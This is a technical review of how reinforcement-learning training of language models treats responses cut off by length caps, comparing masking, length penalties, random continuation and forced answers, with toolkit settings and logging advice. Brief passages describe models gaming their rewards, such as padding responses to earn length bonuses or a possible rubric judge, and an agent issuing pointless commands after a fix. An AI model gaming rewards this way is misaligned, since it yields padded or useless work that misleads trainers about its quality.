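Estimating the missing reward from the unfinished text is plausible, at least for short responses. Hwang and Kim sampled 32 endings from each of many points in responses by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the success rate often settled well before the end. This suggests that unfinished text contains information a value model could learn from. On hard problems, however, the double-rollout measurements showed that the outcome can still be uncertain close to the end.

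### Finishing a random selection

An estimate that is wrong in the same direction for all long responses biases training. Random selection avoids this bias because it uses only real rewards, each with a known probability of appearing.

*PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) starts 16 responses to each prompt and pauses them after 256 tokens. Two small networks use the model's internal activations at that point to predict whether each response will be correct and how many more tokens it will need. From these predictions, *PAIR* sets each response's probability of being continued so that the expected total computation is about half of what finishing all 16 would take. It records the probabilities, uses them to select responses at random, and finishes the selected ones.

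The weights need some care, because GRPO learns from comparisons. Without division by the standard deviation, its update is, apart from a constant factor, an average over all pairs of responses in the group, and each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(R_i - R_j)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i) - \nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big)$$

A pair is usable only if both responses finish. If one continues with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/4, both finish one time in eight, so their comparison counts eight times when they do.

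Suppose a prompt has three responses: a short correct one, a short wrong one, and a correct one that needs 6,000 tokens. The table gives each response's reward minus the mean reward of the others. In the last row, every response has a one-in-two chance of continuing, so the chance that both responses in a pair finish is one in four, and each pair that finishes counts four times.

| Treatment | Short, correct | Short, wrong | Long, correct |
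|---|---|---|---|
| All three finish | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Cap of 4,000, zero reward | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cap of 4,000, masking with removal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random continuation, on average | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

The long response gets an advantage of 2 when it and the wrong one both finish, and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.5. Under the fixed cap, the long response never finishes, so there is no comparison to reweight. Basing the probabilities on a poor prediction makes the update noisier, but the average stays correct as long as none of them is zero and the software sets them before it knows the rewards.

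The noise can be considerable. The recommended settings include a minimum probability of 0.05, although the default configuration lists 0.08. A comparison between two responses at the minimum would count 400 times at 0.05 and 156 times at 0.08.

Nomand and colleagues measured this trade-off on a stored set of finished responses, using 50,000 random draws. When they chose responses by the same predictions but left out the weights, the average update was twelve times further from the correct one. The mean squared error of a single update was still only about a third as large, 0.050 against 0.145, because unweighted updates vary much less. Over many training steps, this variation tends to average out, but the bias does not.

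They then trained two models on mathematics and programming. DUET, the strongest competitor, also divides a limited token budget among prompts and responses.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Tokens relative to GRPO | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 45.0% | 1.00 | 48.2 |
| 1.7B, DUET | 48.0% | 0.52 | 29.4 |
| 1.7B, PAIR | 49.2% | 0.49 | 28.1 |
| 4B, GRPO | 52.4% | 1.00 | 72.5 |
| 4B, DUET | 55.7% | 0.51 | 43.8 |
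| 4B, PAIR | 57.1% | 0.48 | 41.6 |

The theory does not fully explain these results. On average, the weighted update equals the one from finishing all 16 responses, with added noise. That could explain similar accuracy with half the compute, but not a lead of more than four points over GRPO with full groups. The error figures are also inconsistent, since selection without weights has a squared error of 0.050 in one table and 0.218 in another that appears to measure the same thing, while the full method has 0.145 in both. The mathematics of the weights is sound, but the size of the gains needs an independent test.

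The method also doesn't solve the original problem, because responses are still capped at 8,192 tokens. The weights make up for rewards that the random selection removed, but a response that needs 10,000 tokens still cannot finish. A trainer could use the saved tokens to raise the cap, but Nomand and colleagues did not test this.

### Random and fixed cuts in what the model learns from

Hwang and Kim's method scores complete responses and shortens only the part that the update uses. Tests of this method and a similar one can still show whether cutting at a random place matters.

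*Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with two methods that use about half the tokens. One always kept the first half of each response. The other cut each response at a random point and gave later tokens more weight, so a token with a one-in-two chance of being included counted twice. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model and tokens used | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
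|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all | 76.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, random cut | 76.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, first half | 63.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all | 61.0% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random cut | 67.0% | 17.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first half | 36.1% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

The random cut nearly matched full training on the larger model, and its updates took 29% less time. Sang and colleagues also call it equal to full training on the smaller model, because the confidence intervals overlap. But it scored almost nine points lower on AIME 2024, and the intervals overlap mainly because its results varied so much. The fixed cut was clearly worse on the larger model. On the smaller one, it was far behind on average, but its runs varied even more.

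Hwang and Kim found a much smaller difference. They compared a fixed limit of 512 tokens with random cuts of the same average length, using the same smaller model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Average accuracy across six tests was 34.8% with the fixed limit, 35.7% with random cuts and 36.0% with ordinary GRPO.

The results probably differ because the experiments cut responses differently. If a rule keeps only the first half of every response, the model never trains on the part that states the answer. A limit of 512 tokens leaves shorter responses whole, so the model still trains on many complete solutions. Training also had little effect in Hwang and Kim's experiment, where the model already scored 32.9% beforehand, so there was little room for the methods to differ. A fixed cut seems to do the most damage when it always removes the same essential part, as a length cap does to every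 long response.

### Credit for finished problems

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* puts three problems into one response so that finished answers still count if the response is cut off. Its method, Concurrent Constraint Reinforcement, requires the model to solve the problems in order within 8,000 tokens. The accuracy part of the reward is the number of correct answers divided by three.

Suppose the cap stops all four responses in a group, after zero, one, two and one correct answers. Their accuracy rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0. The group would still give no signal if all four responses had the same number of correct answers, for example if none finished its first problem.

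Compared with ordinary GRPO on single problems under a cap of 32,000 tokens, the new method used 82.1% fewer tokens per training step with a 4-billion-parameter model (about 175,000 vs. 975,000) and 79.1% fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one (166,000 vs. 794,000). Over the 8B run, mean response length fell from 6,867 tokens to 5,034, while the average accuracy reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51.

The researchers then tested the models on one problem at a time. Average accuracy over nine mathematics tests rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for the 4B model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the 8B model, and responses became about a quarter shorter. These figures compare each model with itself before training. The paper does not give the accuracy of the GRPO models used for the token counts, or how many tokens each method needs in total to reach the same accuracy. If ordinary GRPO improved the 4B model more than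 5.6 times as much per step, it would need fewer tokens overall.

The method also gives zero for each problem the response doesn't finish. If a response is cut off on the last of three problems, it loses only one third of the reward, but the unfinished problem still counts as a failure, as it would if the whole response got zero. All the tokens in a response also share one advantage, so a bad start on the third problem is rewarded for the two good solutions before it.

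The shared limit can also teach the model to answer too early. Suppose another 3,000 tokens on the first problem would raise its chance of success from 40% to 70%, but leave no room for a later problem that the model solves 60% of the time. The expected number of correct answers would fall by 0.3, so training favours the early answer. A user who asks only the first question would prefer the extra reasoning. The shared limit is therefore better suited to a model whose users care how many tokens each answer takes than to one that will have plenty of room.

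### Resuming in the next step

If a cap exists mainly to avoid waiting for the longest responses, the software can save an unfinished response and continue it later. Fan and colleagues mention that Kimi k1.5 used such partial rollouts, which reuse large parts of earlier responses instead of generating them again.

Continuing a cut-off response in later steps replaces the missing reward with a late one, so the trainer doesn't have to guess u. But the model changes between the parts. With 8,000 tokens per step and a maximum of 24,000, three versions of the model may write one response. An update that uses all of it then learns partly from text that the current model might not have written. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by training on each token only in the step that generated it. Under GRPO, the trainer also can't calculate the group's mean until its last response is finished. The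 responses that finish in the first few steps are all short, so a trainer who updates on whatever has finished starts with a biased sample.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) update the model while it is still writing responses. As soon as an update is ready, the machines that generate text load the new version and continue the same responses. This reached about the same final accuracy as generating in separate batches but used less computation, because machines spent less time idle. Letting training run up to eight updates ahead of generation worked best.

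Neither system lets responses run forever. Resuming makes a high limit cheaper, but a loop still has to end somewhere.

### Forcing an answer at the limit

The software can also interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer. Khatri and colleagues allow 12,288 tokens for reasoning, then insert a sentence that begins "Okay, time is up" and a marker that ends the reasoning. The model then has 2,048 more tokens for its solution. They use this method to keep lengths under control, including in a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours that showed no instability. They also tried a length penalty, which they list among the choices that mainly affect how quickly a model improves and have little effect on its final accuracy.

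*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AnytimeReasoner, a method that cuts each line of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, the model writes four short answers, and their average score is the reward at that point. The original reasoning continues regardless of these answers.

Each token gets credit only for the answers that come after it. Suppose the forced answers are wrong at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and right at 6,000 and 8,000, and all four points count equally. The tokens before 6,000 then get a return of 0.5, and those between 6,000 and 8,000 get 0.25. Training therefore favors reaching the right answer sooner. The scores at earlier points also become part of the baseline for later tokens, which gives a method without a value model a rough estimate of how well each response is going.

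The answering step has its own training, which compares several answers to the same unfinished reasoning. Adding only this training to GRPO clearly improved accuracy, especially when the model had to answer early. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method beat GRPO at every budget up to 8,000 tokens. The run took less than 10% longer because the forced answers are at most 128 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain across budgets was up to about five points, but the lead at the full 8,000 tokens was less consistent.

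Forced answers also change the choice between guessing and continuing. In the earlier example, a guess was worth 0.5 and continuing only 0.4, because half of the attempts to continue hit the cap and earned zero reward. If the software forces an answer from those attempts and half of the forced answers are correct, continuing is worth 0.65. The reward then favors continuing over an early guess, but it gives the model little incentive to stop before the cap unless the trainer also rewards earlier answers, as Qi and colleagues do.

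### Is a forced answer worth the same as a finished one?

Qi and colleagues argue that, with an ideal answering step, a forced answer is on average no better than an answer given after complete reasoning, because the ideal step could ignore the extra text. The score of a forced answer is then a lower bound on u. If finished responses are right 60% of the time, cut-off ones would have been right 40% of the time and forced answers are right 25% of the time, the ideal weight on ∇p is 0.2. Giving cut-off responses zero reward makes the weight 0.6. Using the forced-answer score makes it 0.35, which is closer but still pushes the model too hard towards finishing.

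Some real models spoil a correct answer when they continue, so the bound can fail for a particular response. Models may also be bad at answering from unfinished reasoning, which makes the forced score too low. Qi and colleagues' model seems to have had this weakness, because training that step separately produced a gain. Forcing an answer early also misses any improvement from further reasoning, which Zhou, Rong and Lin measured in their branching experiments.

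Khatri and colleagues found that raising the limit on total generation length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed training at first but eventually led to higher accuracy. Forcing answers at the lower limit apparently did not fully substitute for more reasoning, although the models trained with the higher limit could presumably also use more tokens in the tests.

If the service that runs the model also interrupts it and makes it answer, the user gets the forced answer, so its score is the true reward. Qi and colleagues have this use in mind, since a busy service could stop responses early and still return something useful. If users will let the model finish, a trainer can measure the error in the forced answers' scores by interrupting a random sample of responses for an answer, then letting the same responses finish and comparing the scores.

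## What training runs and toolkits report

Estimating missing rewards takes extra software, and most projects don't use it. They turn on a penalty or masking in an existing training toolkit and describe how the run went. Few train a second model under a different rule for comparison, so their reports show what can happen under a rule but not whether the rule caused it.

### Penalties for not ending

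Penalties for unfinished text are older than training on right-or-wrong answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue a passage and scored the results with a second model that predicted human preferences. They cut each continuation at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 so that people would judge whole sentences. A continuation with no full stop in that range got a fixed reward of −1.

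The second model could have scored the unfinished text, so no reward was missing. The penalty was meant to favor text that ends properly. But because the penalty is a fixed score, a continuation that would otherwise have scored −2 does better by never reaching a full stop. TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, avoids this in its PPO software. If the user switches on a setting called `missing_eos_penalty`, it subtracts an amount from the score of any response without an end-of-sequence token.

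### What the toolkits offer now

TRL offers masking for GRPO through the setting `mask_truncated_completions`, which is off by default. verl's recipe for DAPO training includes the gradual length penalty but leaves out masking, because most of the original runs did not use masking.

According to the verl guide's text, the penalty grows once a response exceeds the maximum length, but in the code it starts 4,096 tokens earlier and reaches its full size at the maximum. Someone who followed the text and set the maximum to 16,384 tokens would start penalising responses at 12,288.

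The *DAPO* documentation page for a third toolkit, ms-swift, recommends settings that turn on both masking and the gradual penalty. The best DAPO run did not use this combination.

Masking does not fully cancel a penalty. If the software computes the group mean before it masks, the penalty lowers the mean and so raises the advantage of every finished response. With a penalty of c, the baseline is pr − c(1 − p), and the weight on ∇p becomes

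$$(1-p)(r+c)$$

The penalty alone gives a push to finish of r + c. When 40% of responses are cut off, adding masking reduces the push to 40% of that, and it shrinks further as more responses finish.

Combining a penalty with masking has a worse effect on hard prompts. In the earlier group of five wrong answers and three cut-off responses, the penalty already gives the wrong answers a positive advantage. Masking then removes the negative advantages of the cut-off responses, so the update only reinforces wrong answers.

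DAPO's own filter, which uses accuracy, would discard this group. The ms-swift page describes a filter that discards only groups whose rewards are all equal. The penalty makes this group's rewards unequal, so ms-swift would apparently keep it.

### When masking removed most of the batch

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a run in which masking seemed to stop the learning. Verma switched on TRL's masking because guides recommended it. Many sound responses were long enough to hit the cap, so masking discarded most of the batch and the reward went flat. The loss curve did not show why. Verma's remedy was to raise the cap so that the long responses could finish.

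Verma's explanation is that too few responses remained in each group for their scores to differ. This is plausible if the software removes masked responses from the group altogether. The table shows how often a group of eight would produce any update, assuming half of the finished responses are right.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | 20% finish | 90% finish |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 57% | 99% |
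| Masking, kept in the baseline | 57% | 99% |
| Masking, removed from the baseline | 31% | 98% |

If the masked responses still count towards the group's mean reward, a single correct response among seven cut-off ones gets a positive advantage, so the group still contributes to training. Masking then leaves as many usable groups as giving cut-off responses zero reward does, although each update uses fewer responses.

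Raising the cap helps under every rule in the table, so the recovery doesn't show that masking caused the stall. A run that gave cut-off responses zero reward might have stalled under the same cap. Verma gives no figures for this run and no comparison with masking switched off at the original cap. The resulting advice to mask only when cut-offs are unusual, and to track how much of the batch each setting discards, is still sensible.

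### The argument against exclusion

The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that nobody should use masking. Users get whatever the model writes, including responses that ramble until they hit a limit. Masking, which kalomaze calls "the absence of pressure", leaves those responses out of training, so the model improves on only a selected part of its behaviour and nothing teaches it to avoid the rest.

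This claim agrees with the gradient for masking with removal, where the weight on ∇p is zero. It is too strong for the version in *DAPO*, which keeps cut-off responses in the baseline and so retains a weight of r(1 − p). kalomaze separately criticises that version for counting a response in the group's average but otherwise ignoring it. This is inconsistent, but the effect on the average is the only thing that pushes the model to finish, so dropping the responses completely would make the main problem worse.

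The post also disputes verl's statement that masking and the gradual penalty overlap. Unlike masking, the penalty pushes towards brevity by scoring a short correct answer higher than a long correct one. The best argument kalomaze sees for using both is that the penalty eventually shortens responses until masking never applies. The weight (1 − p)(r + c) partly supports this, since the penalty keeps working through the baseline. But on prompts where most responses are cut off, few finished responses remain to push the model towards brevity. Kalomaze also notes that many public versions of DAPO omit the penalty.

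The argument is strongest when users face the same limit as in training. When the limit is there only to save compute, counting cut-off responses as failures also creates a mismatch with actual use.

The usual objection to penalties is that they punish sound reasoning. The ms-swift page on DAPO describes the problem as noise, because a low score on a cut-off response doesn't show whether the reasoning was bad or merely long. Chen's measurements on MATH-500 suggest that this is a reasonable objection when the length cap is tight, but that under a generous cap most of the punishment would fall on responses that were going to fail anyway.

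### Open-R1's falling test scores

kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's open project on training reasoning models, as a cautionary example. Its developers called masking essential to stability. They later reported that rewards kept rising in training while scores on separate tests fell, and suspected a mismatch between the training problems and the tests, or between their difficulty levels. They then announced that raising the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128 had solved the problem.

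kalomaze doubts this, because the published curves do not improve steadily with batch size. In the plots labelled BigMath, the run with 64 prompts declined and the one with 128 had not yet done so. In those labelled AIME 2024, the run with 32 prompts declined, the one with 64 held up and the one with 128 seemed to be starting to fall. The post suggests masking as the cause, since hard problems need long responses and masking removes those first.

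That mechanism is possible, but kalomaze admits there are too many other differences to prove it. The runs apparently all used masking, so they cannot show what would have happened without it. Larger batches also make each update less noisy, which could delay a decline from any cause. On a test as small as AIME 2024, a slight drop at the end of a curve is weak evidence for either side.

The post doesn't report how often test responses were cut off or how scores changed with problem difficulty, and both would have helped explain why scores fell. If masking had let responses run too long, the share of cut-off responses should have risen as scores fell. If masking had given the model too little practice on hard problems, scores should have fallen most on those problems.

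### Runs whose responses grew to the cap

In two reported cases where nearly every response hit the cap, other parts of the reward did more to lengthen responses than the rule for cut-off responses did.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested another group's proposed reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. With a cap of 3,072 tokens, response length rose quickly and accuracy fell sharply. By step 54, the cap was cutting off 52.9% of responses.

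Under this reward, a response that rambles to the cap earns a full point for length even if it never gives an answer. A 1,000-token response earns 0.33 for length, so it needs a better than two-in-three chance of being right to match that on average. The cut-off response loses the point for correctness, which deters rambling somewhat, but on hard problems the length bonus outweighs that loss.

A related test by the same researchers shows that even a large penalty may not keep responses away from the cap. Their own method doesn't use known answers. It gives 1 point for the correct format and up to 1 more for length. The setting p (not the finish probability) is the fraction of the cap at which the length reward peaks. At the default of 0.5, a response of 1,536 tokens gets the full point for length, and one at the cap loses a point. The default kept the share of cut-off responses low. When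 they set p to 1, the length reward rose all the way to the cap, and responses quickly approached the limit and began to be cut off.

With p at 1, a response in the right format that ends just before the cap scores almost 2, while a cut-off response without a formatted answer scores 0. Some responses were still cut off. Response length is partly random, so a response near the highest-scoring length can run past the cap. At the other extreme, with p at 0.1, Xin and colleagues saw responses shrink throughout training, and accuracy fell after an early rise.

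In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a judge model scored each response against a list of weighted criteria, and no part of the reward was based explicitly on length. Responses to legal and financial questions still grew from an average of about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. This happened with every judge the researchers tried, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain it.

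A list of criteria can reward length indirectly, because a longer response can cover more of them. Suppose a complete answer meets six of ten equally weighted criteria and a longer one meets seven before the cap stops it. If the judge grades the text as it stands, the unfinished response scores 0.7 and the complete one 0.6. The paper mentions no separate score for cut-off responses, so the judge probably graded them this way. A cut-off response then misses only the points for criteria it had not yet met, which deters overlong responses much less than losing the whole reward would.

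The training logs also list a coefficient of 0.1 for the term that holds a model close to its starting point, but that term never entered the loss. The paper does not establish whether the extra text was useful detail, padding or a way of exploiting the judge. In the finance run where the cut-off share reached 96%, the final score was 0.38, while runs with four other judges scored 0.45 or 0.46. Cut-offs may have lowered the score, but the difference in judges could also explain the gap.

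### Runs whose responses collapsed

Responses can also shrink to almost nothing. In one medical run from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, average length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The model's final score on the full test was 0.03, down from 0.29 before training.

A strong push to finish could cause this, but the cap was 5,000 tokens and responses averaged 808, so no more than 16% could have reached it, even if all the others had been empty. The judge is a more likely cause. On the hard test questions, it agreed with stronger judges on only 52% of verdicts, close to chance. Its errors cannot be the whole explanation, because a larger model trained with the same judge ended at 0.34, about where it had started. The smaller model may have been easier to push into degenerate behavior.

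Length penalties are another way to cause a collapse. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. Their reward combines the correctness and format of the answer with a score for the reasoning and a term that favours short reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \gamma\,R_{\text{criteria}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{L}\right)$$

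Here L is a reference length. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 0.15, meeting a criterion with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.1 points, as much as shortening the reasoning by two thirds of L. As long as criteria like this separate good responses from bad ones, the points for meeting them can offset the points for shorter reasoning.

That balance could fail as the model improves. Once every response in a group is correct and meets every criterion, only length still differs, and GRPO gives it full weight. Yu and colleagues drop any criterion on which all responses in a group get the same verdict, and have another model write replacements. They introduced this to keep the training signal useful, but it should also keep the length term from dominating. They report that reasoning length stabilized rather than collapsing or growing indefinitely.

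They also varied δ. On a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy was 63.7% at 0.05, 66.1% at 0.10, 65.8% at 0.15 and 64.4% at 0.20. They attribute the lower scores to overlong reasoning at one end of the range and excessive compression at the other. The pattern is plausible, but the sampling error of each score is about 1.5 points. The length term also applies to every response, finished or not, so the experiment doesn't test how to score a cut-off one.

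### Limits on agents

An agent works through a task in rounds, in each of which it writes some reasoning and a command, then reads the result. Limits on the number of rounds, the running time or the total text can each stop a whole attempt, and what information is missing depends on which limit stopped it.

A time limit can stop a good attempt because a server was slow. If the delay is unrelated to the quality of the work, the interrupted attempts would have succeeded about as often as similar ones that finished, so masking with removal is the right rule. But if the agent caused the timeout by starting a program that never ends, masking would leave that mistake unpenalized. Both cases look the same in a log that records only "timeout".

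A limit on rounds is closer to a length cap, because attempts that are going badly tend to need more rounds. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that analyses data by writing code until it submits an answer or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The reward has separate parts for code that runs, for conclusions that follow from earlier findings, and for the final answer. An attempt that runs out of rounds has no submitted answer, but its code and intermediate conclusions can still be scored. Only part of the reward is therefore unknown, and a trainer could keep the known parts instead of masking the attempt or giving it zero overall.

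Developers of large agents have handled cut-off responses differently. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a web research agent from Alibaba, describes leaving some failed attempts out of the update, including those that exceed a length limit before answering, because training on all failures made the run unstable. *Kimi K2* (2025), on a large model from Moonshot AI, describes a token budget for each type of task and a penalty for responses that exceed it. The budget is partly a deliberate condition of the task, since it is meant to stop responses from growing. Neither choice is evidence against the other, because the two systems also differ in their data and starting models.

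Masking can also remove rewards that are too high, as shown by DeepSWE, the coding agent whose developers recommended masking. An agent may fix a bug early and then issue pointless commands until it hits a limit. The tests pass, so without masking the whole attempt, including those commands, would earn a positive reward. *FrogNano* gives such attempts half credit, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

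### Quantities worth logging

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if the projects had recorded a few more numbers. Average reward combines the finish probability p and the accuracy r of finished responses, so projects need to log the two separately.

| Finished share | Finished accuracy | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The model answers too early | Accuracy on hard problems with a longer limit |
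| Falls | Rises | Masking with removal, or weak attempts running on to the cap | Share of all responses that are both finished and correct |
| Falls | Steady | More loops, or longer sound reasoning | Repetition near the cut |
| Steady | Falls | Harder problems, or a fault in the checker | A sample of answers marked wrong |

Trainers should break down the cut-off share by difficulty. An overall share of 20% could mean 5% on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, if a third of the problems are hard. Trainers should set the difficulty labels before training, using the starting model's accuracy under a generous cap. If the labels were based on current training scores, a problem could count as hard only because the cap keeps cutting off the responses.

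Trainers should log repetition as a share of all responses, not just of the cut-off ones, and use a check that detects repeated passages of any length.

The share of groups with unequal rewards shows how much of the batch the model can learn from. Verma recommends measuring it on a small sample before a long run, and sorting the remaining groups into all right and all wrong, because those need opposite remedies. When the length cap is tight, it also helps to check whether the responses in the all-wrong groups finished. If they all did, the problem is probably too hard, but if the cap stopped them all, the model may only need a higher cap.

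This measure can also keep a trainer from abandoning a run too soon. One of Verma's runs started at 1.2% accuracy and reached only 5.0% by step 10, but rose to 29.7% by step 20. Rewards within groups had varied from early on, which distinguished this run from one that was learning nothing.

Filtering can hide the same information. With verl's example settings, each update needs 512 usable prompts. The software generates responses to 1,536 prompts at a time and stops with an error only after ten unsuccessful rounds, so a run could discard 29 of every 30 prompts without warning. Trainers should record the share of usable groups before filtering, and again after masking, to see which step is removing the data.
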